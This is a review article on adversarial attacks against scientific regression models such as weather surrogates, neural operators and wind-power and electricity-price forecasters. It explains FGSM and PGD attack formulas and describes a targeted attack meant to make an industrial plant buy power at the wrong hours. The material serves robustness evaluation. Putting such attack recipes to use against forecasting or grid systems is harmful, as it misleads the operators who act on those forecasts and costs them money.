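# Adversarial vulnerability in learned regression and scientific models

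## What are adversarial perturbations and learned scientific models?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen by optimisation to make the output as wrong as possible or to push it towards a particular value. Researchers first found the problem in image classifiers. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show a photograph of a peacock that a network labels correctly, and a copy, altered too faintly for the eye to notice, that the network labels a scorpion. Scientists now use similar networks to forecast the weather, compute airflow around a wing and replace other slow calculations. These networks output numbers instead of labels, and anyone who acts on those numbers has reason to ask whether the networks have the same weakness.

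### Models that output numbers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines classification as learning in which the predicted labels are discrete, and regression as learning in which they are continuous. A classifier might output "peacock", while a regression model might output tomorrow's temperature at a weather station or the pressure at every point on a wing. An attack on a classifier either changes the label, by pushing the input across a boundary between two classes, or fails. Almost any change to a regression model's input changes the output a little, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack.

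Many regression models in science are surrogates, learned models that replace a slower physical simulation. A conventional simulation solves partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in space and time, on a fine grid and often through many iterations. A surrogate is trained on examples and then produces its answer in one pass. Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design*, cite speed-ups of 45,000 times for a weather forecast and 700,000 times for carbon dioxide storage. They also stress that their surrogates are differentiable, which means a computer can work out with little computation how the output would respond to a change in each input. Engineers use these derivatives to search for better designs, but an attacker can also use them to find small input changes that cause large errors.

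The surrogates they describe are neural operators, networks that map one function or field to another, for example a boundary condition to a flow field. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) gives as a typical use the solution of a whole class of equations, with varying boundary conditions, coefficients and geometries. An ordinary network takes a fixed list of numbers and returns another, which ties it to the grid of its training data. A neural operator builds its layers from integrals:

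∫ κ(x, y) a(y) dy

Here a is the input function, and κ is a learned weight linking the input at point y to the output at point x. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over the available grid points, so one trained network can accept coarser or finer grids. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a popular variant, which splits the field into waves of different lengths and multiplies each by learned coefficients. The network's input is still a list of grid values, which an attacker can alter.

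Physics-informed neural networks include the governing equation in their training loss. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, described a network that takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. Its loss adds the mismatch with known initial and boundary values to the residual, which measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation at a set of scattered points where the solution need not be known. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms a shock, training with 100 known values and 10,000 scattered points gave a relative error of 0.00067. *Adaptive Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes a common form of the loss with separately weighted terms for the equation, the boundary and the initial condition, plus a term for any measurements. The residual contains derivatives of the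 output with respect to position and time, but it is penalized only at the sampled points, so the network may not respond properly to small shifts in those inputs elsewhere.

Forecasting models usually work step by step, or autoregressively. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022), uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. Each weather state holds 235,680,480 values (227 variables at each of about a million grid points). The model then uses its prediction as input and repeats, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps, and early errors carry into every later step. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) reports a test of two neural operators making step-by-step predictions of a simulated flow. Errors accumulated in both, but more slowly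 in the one whose training had also constrained its derivatives.

### How the attacks work

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make an image classifier return a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Many of these also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. On handwritten digits, the second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

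An early suspicion was that deep networks are wildly nonlinear and therefore erratic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the reverse: networks behave too much like linear functions, and a linear function of many inputs is already enough. Each input needs to change only slightly, provided that all the changes push the output the same way. That idea gave them a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

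x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the input, f the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each component of x. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every component by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of them.

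The FGSM formula also applies to regression. If the loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)², its gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), so FGSM raises an output that is already too high and lowers one that is already too low. Where the model is exactly right, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. An attacker can then start from a random nearby point, or raise or lower the output directly. To drive the output towards a chosen value t, the attacker reduces (f(x) − t)² instead.

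FGSM takes a single step, and a curved function can defeat it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest permitted input whenever a step has gone too far. For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at different perturbations but did nearly the same damage, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is evidence about image classifiers, and nothing guarantees it for a weather model. It does give a reason to distrust a claim of robustness that rests on FGSM alone.

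Both methods need the gradient, so they are usually white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Bastounis and colleagues describe two ways to attack a model without access to its gradient. One is to estimate the gradient by changing inputs slightly and observing the output. For GraphCast, which takes two weather states as input, changing one value at a time would require about 471 million extra runs to estimate a single gradient. The other is to train a stand-in model, attack that, and rely on the perturbation to transfer to the original. White-box tests are useful even when no attack is expected, because they search for the worst case. Full knowledge is also a realistic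 assumption for scientific models whose code and weights are public.

### Budgets and the random-noise control

Any model fails if the input changes enough, so a test needs a perturbation budget, which is a limit on the size of the change together with a measure of size. A budget in the maximum norm, ℓ∞, limits the largest change to any single input, and this norm is the natural choice for FGSM. A budget in the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change some inputs more by changing others less.

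For images, researchers pick a budget that keeps the altered picture looking like the original. People don't judge a pressure field by eye, so a sensible budget there is based on something physical, such as instrument error. It also has to put variables with different units, such as kelvins and metres per second, on a common scale. One way is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, its typical spread around the mean, so that a budget of 0.01 means a hundredth of that spread.

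The choice of norm for measuring perturbation size can reverse a conclusion about vulnerability, so a result means little without its perturbation budget, including the norm used. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives a case in which adding inputs to a linear model makes it steadily more vulnerable under the maximum norm but less vulnerable under the Euclidean norm.

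Even with a budget, a large error after an attack could mean only that the model tolerates no disturbance of that size. To check this, the tester applies random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial one. If the random ones do little harm, the direction of the change must be responsible. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this random-noise control with GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The random perturbation and FGSM both add or subtract exactly 0.1 at each pixel, so they are equally large by either norm and differ only in their pattern of signs. The network labelled 89% of the images correctly both before and after the random perturbation, but only 18% under FGSM, where guessing would give 10%.

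Szegedy and colleagues had earlier made a rougher comparison, using random noise much larger than the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

### A regression example with 10,000 inputs

A linear regression model shows where the gap between random and chosen changes comes from, and that the gap does not depend on deep networks or class boundaries. For example, a model could multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 and add up the results. The inputs are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent terms add, so the output has a variance of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, and a standard deviation of 1.

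Suppose an attacker changes every input by 0.01, a hundredth of its standard deviation. The weights are all positive, so raising every input increases the output the most. Each change raises the output by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the 10,000 changes together raise it by 1, which is the output's standard deviation.

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.0001², which gives a standard deviation of 0.01. So the output typically moves by about 0.01, and a random draw that moved it by even 0.05 would turn up less than once in a million tries. Writing n for the number of inputs, w for the weight and ε for the size of each change, the comparison is

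worst case: n · ε · w  
random signs: √n · ε · w  
ratio: √n

which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. No feasible number of random tests would stumble on the worst case, which needs all 10,000 signs to agree.

Under the maximum norm, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is largest when the weights are equal and falls to 1 when only one weight is nonzero. Under a Euclidean budget, the ratio is about √n for any linear model, whatever its weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) cites the same square-root law for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear ones. A smooth nonlinear model is nearly linear over a small enough range, so the same formulas give a reasonable first estimate for a surrogate, with the gradient in place of the weights.

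The ratio compares two perturbations. Whether the worst one shifts the output by a lot relative to its normal variation depends on the data. If the 10,000 inputs all rose and fell together, as neighbouring points in a smooth temperature field nearly do, the output would have a standard deviation of 100, and the attacker's shift of 1 would be only 1% of that.

Ribeiro and Schön calculate how much such an attack can increase a model's error. If a linear model's prediction is off by e on the original input, the largest error within a maximum-norm budget δ is exactly |e| + δ × (sum of absolute weights). They apply this to a model that averages many weak, noisy readings of one hidden quantity. With 10,000 readings, the weights are again 0.01 and the usual error is about 0.01, so the model looks excellent on test data. An attack with a budget of 0.01 can add 1 to the error, a hundred times the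 usual amount. Their set-up helps the attacker because it keeps the overall length of the input vector constant, so each reading shrinks as more are added and a fixed budget becomes larger relative to each reading. In their example, tampering with the readings does not change the hidden quantity, so the whole shift in the prediction is error. If the true quantity were itself the weighted sum of the inputs, it would also move by 1 and the attack would cause no error.

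## When the true answer also changes, what counts as a failure?

A photograph of a peacock still shows a peacock after an attacker alters its pixels slightly, so any new label is a mistake. In a physical problem, a small change to the input can change the true answer. Tilting a wing slightly more steeply, for example, changes its lift. When a surrogate model's output changes after a small change to its input, some or all of the output change may therefore be correct.

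Definitions of adversarial perturbations for classifiers often require the true label to stay the same, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare three looser definitions. The first requires the new prediction to differ from the old prediction, the second from the original input's true label, and the third from the altered input's true label. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original input and nearby inputs share a true label. If nearby inputs have different true labels, even a perfect classifier can count as vulnerable under the first two definitions, because it correctly changes its answer.

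A bad classifier can also look robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output yes only when every bit on a given list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits, and the learned rule lists those 10 plus 90 others. On a typical random input, an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change the learned rule's output. But flipping about 5 bits is enough to make the true answer yes while the learned rule still outputs no.

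Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a prediction against the altered input's true label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this is typically impossible to measure, because altered inputs usually come without labels. But developers of a surrogate for a simulation can usually get the true answer by running the original solver on the altered input.

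### Three measures of damage

Let f be the model, F the true map from inputs to outputs, x the original input and d the perturbation. Double bars mean the size of a difference, such as its root mean square over a grid.

prediction change: ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖  
old-truth error: ‖f(x + d) − F(x)‖  
recomputed-truth error: ‖f(x + d) − F(x + d)‖

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) treats these as three possible objectives for an attack. They are equally useful for scoring an attack.

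Prediction change requires nothing but the model. It shows how strongly the model responds, but not how strongly it should.

Old-truth error requires one correct answer, which the test data already contain. It is the right measure when the perturbation falsifies a reading without changing the system being measured. For example, tampering with a thermometer doesn't change the weather a forecaster is trying to predict. But a conventional solver given the false reading would also go wrong, and old-truth error can't show whether the learned model did any worse.

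Researchers obtain the recomputed truth, the correct output for the perturbed input, by running the trusted solver or repeating the measurement. A perfect surrogate has zero recomputed-truth error under any perturbation. Calculating this error requires an extra solver run, and the result is only as accurate as the solver.

Old-truth error and recomputed-truth error differ by at most the change in the true answer, ‖F(x + d) − F(x)‖. An old-truth result is therefore still good evidence against a model if the true answer could not have changed nearly as much as the prediction did.

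Researchers sometimes mix these measures within one paper. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a model of the methane molecule, they used a quantum-mechanical program to compute new answers for the shifted atom positions and compared the model's predictions with those. In their airfoil test, they kept the original reference solution. They shifted only the coordinates of the surface points where the network predicts pressure, and left the wing's shape and the flow conditions alone because small changes there might alter the flow. But pressure varies along a wing, so some of the error they measured may be a real difference in pressure between the original and shifted points.

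Comparing against random noise does not remove this doubt, because real systems also respond more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. If the true quantity in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs were the weighted sum itself, the model would have no error, but adversarial changes would still move its output a hundred times as much as random ones.

### Why mismatch does the harm

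A little calculus shows what a model has to get right. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. With J_f for the model's Jacobian and J_F for the true system's, a small perturbation gives

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J_f d  
F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + J_F d

Subtracting the second line from the first, and writing e(x) = f(x) − F(x) for the model's error, gives

e(x + d) ≈ e(x) + (J_f − J_F) d

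So the perturbation adds an error of (J_f − J_F)d. The harm comes from the sensitivity mismatch, the difference between how strongly the model and the true system respond to the same change. A very sensitive model does no harm if the true system is equally sensitive in the same directions. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *StablePDENet*, using an identity that is exact even for large perturbations: the model's response equals the true response plus the change in the model's error. They therefore argue against training a model simply to respond less, because that would suppress real physical effects along with spurious ones.

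A model can also respond too little. A model that always returns the same number has a Jacobian of zero, so its prediction never changes and it is perfectly robust by that measure. But its error still grows by the full J_F d whenever the true answer changes.

An example with two thermometers shows both kinds of mismatch. Suppose the true answer is the temperature at the first thermometer, x₁, and the second reading, x₂, happens to equal x₁ in all the training data. A model that computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ is then perfect on every training example, and on every test example from the same source, because 5x − 4x = x. If x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1, the true answer rises by 0.1, but the model's output rises by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

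The formula gives the same result. The model's Jacobian is (5, −4) and the true one is (1, 0), so the mismatch is (4, −4). The dot product of the mismatch and the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) gives an added error of 0.8. If both readings rise by 0.1, the added error is zero. The two readings always agreed in the data, so no ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

Other models fit the data just as well, including the average of the two readings and x₁ alone. The three models score as follows for the same perturbation.

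| Model | Prediction change | Old-truth error | Recomputed-truth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Prediction change and old-truth error both rank the average above x₁, even though x₁ is exactly right. Only recomputed-truth error shows that the average responds too little. If an attacker had falsified the readings while the real temperature stayed the same, old-truth error would be the right measure, and the average would be the best of the three models. So a tester has to decide whether the perturbation represents a change in the world or an error in the data.

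Huang and colleagues measured how much the true solution and the network's output each changed per unit of input change, and separately measured the mismatch between those two responses. On the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the sag of a loaded string, the true response was 0.0084 and their baseline network's was 9.7, more than 1,000 times too strong. Any of the three measures would have exposed this error. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves at a fixed frequency, the same kind of network had a response of 0.0140, close to the true 0.0143, but the mismatch was 0.0035, about a quarter of the true response. The network's output changed by about the right amount but in partly the wrong pattern, so comparing the overall strength of the two responses isn't enough.

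### Putting the solver inside the attack

An attack designed for a classifier holds the correct answer fixed while it searches. Applied to a surrogate, such an attack favours inputs that change the prediction a lot, even when the true answer changes too. Sun notes that earlier attacks on regression models also held the answer fixed, because their developers could not compute a new one.

A solver-integrated attack recomputes the truth at every step. It runs the model and the solver on the current perturbed input, takes the difference e between their outputs, and changes the input so as to increase that difference. The gradient of half the squared error is

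(J_f − J_F)ᵀ e

where ᵀ marks the transpose of the matrix. The model's part, J_fᵀe, comes from the same software that trains the network. The solver's part, J_Fᵀe, requires an adjoint, a companion to a numerical model that computes how a chosen output quantity depends on every earlier input. Some solvers have one, and Sun wrote solvers that standard software can differentiate. Without either, an attacker could change one input value at a time, but for a field of 256 by 256 points Sun counts 131,072 solver runs for a single step.

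A compromise that takes less computation is to recompute the solver's output at every step but treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. The gradient is then J_fᵀe, which can point in a poor direction. For example, let the truth be 100a + b and the model 100a + 2b. The model's error depends only on b, so an attack using the full gradient perturbs only b. The compromise follows the model's sensitivities, 100 to a and 2 to b, so it perturbs almost only a, which doesn't affect the error. If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited to 0.1, the full attack adds an error of 0.1 and the compromise adds about 0.002.

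In Sun's tests, attacks using the full gradient generally found the largest errors, but they took more time and memory. One attack step on a simulated two-dimensional flow took about 7.2 seconds and used 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.9 seconds and 5 gigabytes when no gradient passed through the solver.

Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, had earlier written an attack objective that compares the model with the solver at the perturbed input. In two of their three tests, they could not run the solver on that input because their network used fields that kept only one grid point in eight, and the solver needed full fields. Instead, they generated 5,000 random fields for one equation and 10,000 for the other, picked the one closest to each perturbed input, and used the solver's answer for that field. Their plots show that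 the chosen field could be very different from the perturbed one. The measured error therefore includes the difference between the two fields, which a larger perturbation can increase. In the third test, they ran the solver on the perturbed field itself. The error grew more slowly with the perturbation budget in that test, and Adesoji and Chen suggest the exact solver as one possible reason.

The solver is needed only to score a perturbation, not to find it. Huang and colleagues searched for perturbations that increased the old-truth error, then ran the solver on the resulting inputs to measure the networks' actual errors. An error found this way is real, though a better search might find a larger one.

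### When the true system is very sensitive

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) describes adversarial failure as a prediction that diverges from the physics even though a well-posed equation "produces a nearly identical output for the perturbed input". An equation is well-posed if it has exactly one solution, which depends continuously on the input. Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the input has a small effect on the solution, but it doesn't determine how small the change must be.

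The Helmholtz equation shows how large a correct response can be. A driving force with n half-waves across the domain produces a wave of the same shape, multiplied by

1 / ((nπ)² − κ²)

where κ sets the frequency. As κ approaches 3π, the system comes close to resonance with the third shape. Huang and colleagues calculate a largest response of 0.031 at κ = 3.5π and 0.528 at κ = 3π + 0.1, which is 17 times as strong. Such a system is ill-conditioned, meaning that small input changes have large effects. A surrogate that damped those effects would look stable and give wrong answers.

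In chaotic systems, a small change to the starting point changes the true answer more and more over time. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, ran a trusted turbulence solver twice from starting points 0.1% apart. The gap between the runs grew by a factor of 2.7 every 1.15 turnover times, where a turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over. The two flows stayed closely correlated for seven turnover times, but after ten the correlation had fallen below 0.5.

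In a long enough simulation of a chaotic system, even an excellent surrogate with a tiny error would disagree with the solver, so a large error against the solver's recomputed answer is no evidence of a fault. Only statistics such as the average energy at each scale remain comparable. The same limit applies to long weather forecasts.

Comparing a surrogate with the solver works well over short periods. Dai and colleagues searched for the perturbation that grew fastest in a single step of 0.05 turnover times. The worst they found for the solver grew by 3.6%, while the worst for a surrogate grew to 2.86 times its size, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Fine-grained random noise shrank to 42% of its size in the solver but grew by 4% in the surrogate. The surrogate failed within about one turnover time, far too early for chaos to explain it.

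### Unfamiliar and impossible inputs

The model 5x₁ − 4x₂ goes wrong only when the thermometers disagree, which they never did in training. Many adversarial inputs are unfamiliar in this way. Neighbouring points in a temperature field have nearly equal values, so a perturbation that alternates from point to point is unlike anything in the training data. The model may fail on it just because it is unfamiliar. Testing a random perturbation with the same size and texture helps to distinguish this explanation from the effect of a carefully chosen direction.

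Good test scores are weak evidence that a model will be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026), the Fourier neural operator was the most accurate of three designs on familiar inputs for all five kinds of equation, but the rankings changed substantially on shifted ones. Such failures matter only if the inputs will occur in use. In Dai and colleagues' turbulence study, unfamiliar inputs arose without any attacker because the surrogate took its own predictions as input. Within a turnover time, small errors had carried it to states unlike any in the training simulations. The solver still had a definite answer for those states, so the surrogate's errors were real failures.

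Other inputs are physically impossible, and a solver may have no answer for them. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into any small volume as flows out. Dai and colleagues removed the part of each perturbed state that broke this rule, then gave the corrected state to both the solver and the surrogate. In Sun's test of seepage through porous ground, the attack could only switch grid cells between two permeability values, 3 and 12. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) also required perturbations to satisfy physical constraints, for surrogates of nuclear reactor cooling.

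The right restriction again depends on the purpose of the test. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for changes to the atmosphere that would alter rainfall, so its perturbations have to be plausible states of the air and must not exploit flaws in the forecasting model. Someone who tampers with a data feed can also use physically impossible inputs, so a test of tampering can include them, though a simple check on incoming data might stop many of them.

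### What a convincing experiment needs

An experiment that blames a learned model for a bad output has to rule out the other explanations. A convincing one does the following:

- It states the perturbation budget, with its norm and physical basis, and the inputs the attacker may change.
- It reports the error on the original input, so that readers can see how much the perturbation added.
- It runs the trusted solver on exactly the same perturbed input, with the same grid and outside forces, and reports how far the truth moved. If nobody can recompute the truth, it estimates how far the truth could have moved. If the perturbation stands for false data, it reports the old-truth error as well.
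- It applies several random perturbations of the same size and smoothness, and compares each prediction with its own recomputed truth.
- It attacks each model directly, using many steps and several starting points. A single step can miss badly: in a model with one input, Zhang and colleagues found a temperature at which random noise did more harm than FGSM. Huang and colleagues designed their perturbations against one network and tested three on them, which treats all three alike but doesn't find the worst case for the other two.
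- It keeps the inputs physically possible, or explains why impossible ones could arrive.
- For a chaotic system, it compares individual values only over times short enough for two runs of the trusted solver to agree.
- It covers many inputs and reports the spread of results as well as the most striking case.

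## Do attacks succeed in unrelated sciences?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked five unrelated scientific models and concluded that the vulnerability is "a broad and general characteristic of AI systems". The models forecast the weather, compute the energy of a molecule, predict the pressure on a wing, describe matter too hot for protons to exist, and choose a radio beam for a phone. Each attack used single-step FGSM, with random perturbations of the same size as a control. The tests differ in most other ways, including the number of inputs the attacker could change.

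| Model | Inputs attacked | Size of change | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (weather) | 20.7 million grid values, at every step | 0.05, "roughly 5%" | Recorded weather |
| DeePMD (methane) | 15 atom coordinates | 0.05, "about 1%" | New quantum calculation for the moved atoms |
| NNfoil-C (wing) | 2 coordinates at each of 200 points | 3% | Flow solver, at the original points |
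| Quark-gluon model | 1 temperature | 0.005 or 0.01 GeV | Supercomputer calculations |
| Beam selector (phone) | Recent signal-strength readings | 0.2, "about 5%" | Data rate achieved |

### Five models, five kinds of test

FourCastNet forecasts 20 weather variables on a global grid, in six-hour steps like GraphCast's. Zhang and colleagues ran the published model from ten starting dates in 2018. When they perturbed the inputs with FGSM, the forecast wind maps contained patterns missing from the real weather, and the errors were larger than with random noise. Forecasts from randomly perturbed inputs looked normal, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

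But the attack perturbed the input at every step, including the model's own earlier predictions. Someone who tampers with weather observations can alter only the initial condition, and would have to break into the forecasting computer to alter later inputs. FGSM also uses the correct answer to compute its loss, and that answer isn't yet known when a real forecast is made. Nobody ran a trusted weather model from the same perturbed states, so the test can't show how much of the change in the forecast was a correct response to the altered states. The 5% perturbation budget has no stated link to the errors in real weather data.

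DeePMD-kit is software for training networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a network on 160 arrangements of methane's five atoms and tested the network on 40 others. After the attacks moved the atoms, the researchers recomputed the true energies and forces with VASP, the quantum-mechanical program that had also produced the training data. The network's predictions were far from the recomputed values, especially under FGSM.

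A well-chosen direction has a limited advantage over a random one when there are only 15 coordinates to change. By the square-root law from the earlier regression example, the worst perturbation changes the output at most about four times (√15) as much as a typical random one, as long as the response is roughly linear. Ordinary errors in atom positions are therefore almost as much of a concern here as an attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that random noise is more likely to line up with the gradient when a model has few inputs.

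Describing the budget as 1% is misleading, because a percentage of a coordinate depends on where the origin lies. Such software normally measures positions in ångströms, and a carbon–hydrogen bond is about 1.09 ångströms long, so a shift of 0.05 is closer to 5% of the bond's length. That is still realistic, since vibrating hydrogen atoms regularly move that far. The bigger limitation is that the test covers only one small molecule and a network trained on very little data. Developers of larger models sometimes search for damaging displacements and add them to the training set.

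NNfoil-C is a physics-informed network for a family of wings. Its 16 inputs are two position coordinates, the flow speed, the angle of the wing and twelve numbers describing the wing's shape. The attack moved 200 points on the wing's surface by 3% of their coordinates. Over six test cases, the error in the predicted pressure was mostly below 10% with random noise, but with FGSM it was almost always above 10% and reached 20%. Some of that error may be a real difference in pressure between the old and new points, as the previous section explained.

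Although the attack changed 400 numbers, it gives little evidence of the many-input weakness seen in image classifiers. The network computes the pressure at each point from that point's two coordinates and the shared wing and flow settings. FGSM therefore chooses among only four diagonal moves at each of the 200 points, and a random move matches its choice a quarter of the time. With a linear response, even the best moves could raise the error to at most 1.7 times its level under random moves. The square-root law contributes a factor of √2, and the rest arises because a chosen move can always add to the existing error, while a random one reduces it about half the time. This bound is not far below the reported gap, so a fairly smooth network with moderate errors could have produced most of it.

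The quark-gluon model takes only temperature as input. Its networks output effective masses for quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and standard formulas convert those masses into pressure. The model was trained on 50 values calculated on supercomputers. FGSM did more harm than random noise at most temperatures between 0.20 and 0.34 GeV, but less at 0.24 GeV.

With one input, only two perturbations of a given size exist, up and down, and the random-noise result is the average of the two. If that average is worse than FGSM's result, the opposite direction must be worse still, so FGSM picked the less harmful one. It did so because the slope at the starting point was a poor guide to the error further along. Running the model once more, in the other direction, would have found the worst case. The result reveals little about hidden weaknesses, because anyone can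 plot a function of one variable and see where it goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues also don't state whether they compared predictions with the true pressure at the original temperature or at the shifted one. Pressure rises with temperature, so using the original temperature would count some correct changes as errors.

The beam selector is a decision model. There isn't time to measure all 16 of a phone antenna's possible beams, so a network measures three and uses recent readings to choose one. It scores each beam for expected long-term signal quality, and the phone uses the beam with the highest score. A small change in the scores can switch the choice, much as it can switch a classifier's label. An FGSM attack cut the data rate by 27%, from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second.

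False readings don't change which beam is actually best, so the correct answer doesn't have to be recomputed for this test. Another transmitter could plausibly cause interference of this size, though it would have to compute and send the right pattern in real time. The attack removed the network's advantage, reducing the rate to about that of the older method, which sweeps through the beams. The older method was tested only with random noise, so the results don't show which method is harder to attack.

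### Wind-power forecasts

Research on power grids includes a better-controlled test. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked two kinds of model that use wind-speed forecasts to predict wind power for the next eight hours. One predicts the output of a single wind farm, using a network that processes values in sequence. The other predicts the output of all of Germany from weather maps, using a type of network common in image recognition.

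They chose their budget on physical grounds, allowing each wind speed to change by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Such a change should never alter the true output by more than 10% of capacity, according to their calculation from the power curve of a turbine common in Germany. They attacked with 100 steps of PGD and, as a control, tried 100 random perturbations of each input. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of installed capacity.

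| Forecast | No perturbation | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| All of Germany | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |

Heinrich and colleagues measured these errors against the original power output rather than recomputing it. Under the 10% limit, the true output for Germany could have changed by at most about 10 points, so at least 36 of the 46 points are the model's own error. Random noise of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that an accurate regression model can have a severe adversarial weakness.

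For single farms, the attack added only 2.4 points. The true output could easily have changed by that much, so the model may have responded correctly to different winds. A second experiment supports this reading. Heinrich and colleagues tried to make the models predict a particular false pattern, such as steadily rising power or a zigzag. The national model followed the false patterns closely within the normal budget. In an example from the single-farm model, the forecast didn't match the target closely until the attack could change the wind speeds by 3 standard deviations, about 10 metres per second. By then the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as they would need to for a real turbine to produce that output.

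Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The national model uses 42,500 wind speeds, from five hourly maps of 100 by 85 points, while the single-farm model uses eight, one for each hour. Under the square-root law, a chosen direction can have an advantage of up to about 200 in the national model and 3 in the single-farm model. This fits their explanation, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and country, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of input count. Attacking a national model that uses coarser maps would test the explanation more directly.

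### From a bad forecast to a bad decision

A wrong forecast does damage only if somebody acts on it. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) traced the effect of an attack from the forecast to its cost. They trained a network to predict Germany's hourly electricity prices for the next day from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. A second program then scheduled production at an energy-intensive plant, such as one that makes metal by electrolysis, for the hours when predicted prices were low.

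An attacker doesn't know tomorrow's prices, so the true answer is missing from the loss. Kortmann and Cramer used the model's own forecast in its place, with a little random noise added so that the gradient wouldn't be zero. They also designed a targeted attack meant to make the plant buy at the wrong times. Its target price for each hour was

target = m − 3 · (p − m)

where p is the predicted price and m is the day's average. If the average is 80 euros, an hour predicted at 50 euros gets a target of 170, and an hour predicted at 110 gets a target of −10. To make the tampering harder to notice, they removed any change that predicted solar power at night, and reset negative values of demand or generation to zero.

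When the perturbations were small enough to be hard for a person to detect, the plant kept about 90% of the money it saved by shifting production instead of running at a steady rate. Larger perturbations could wipe out more of the savings, but their direction mattered more than their size. If an attack raises every predicted price by the same large amount, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and a plant with a fixed daily output keeps the same schedule. A much smaller error that swaps cheap and expensive hours costs the plant money. Standard measures of forecast error don't distinguish between these cases, so they can overstate or understate the harm. Kortmann and Cramer therefore recommend designing attacks around the scheduling decision. Their own attack targeted only the price forecast, so a stronger one might cost the plant more.

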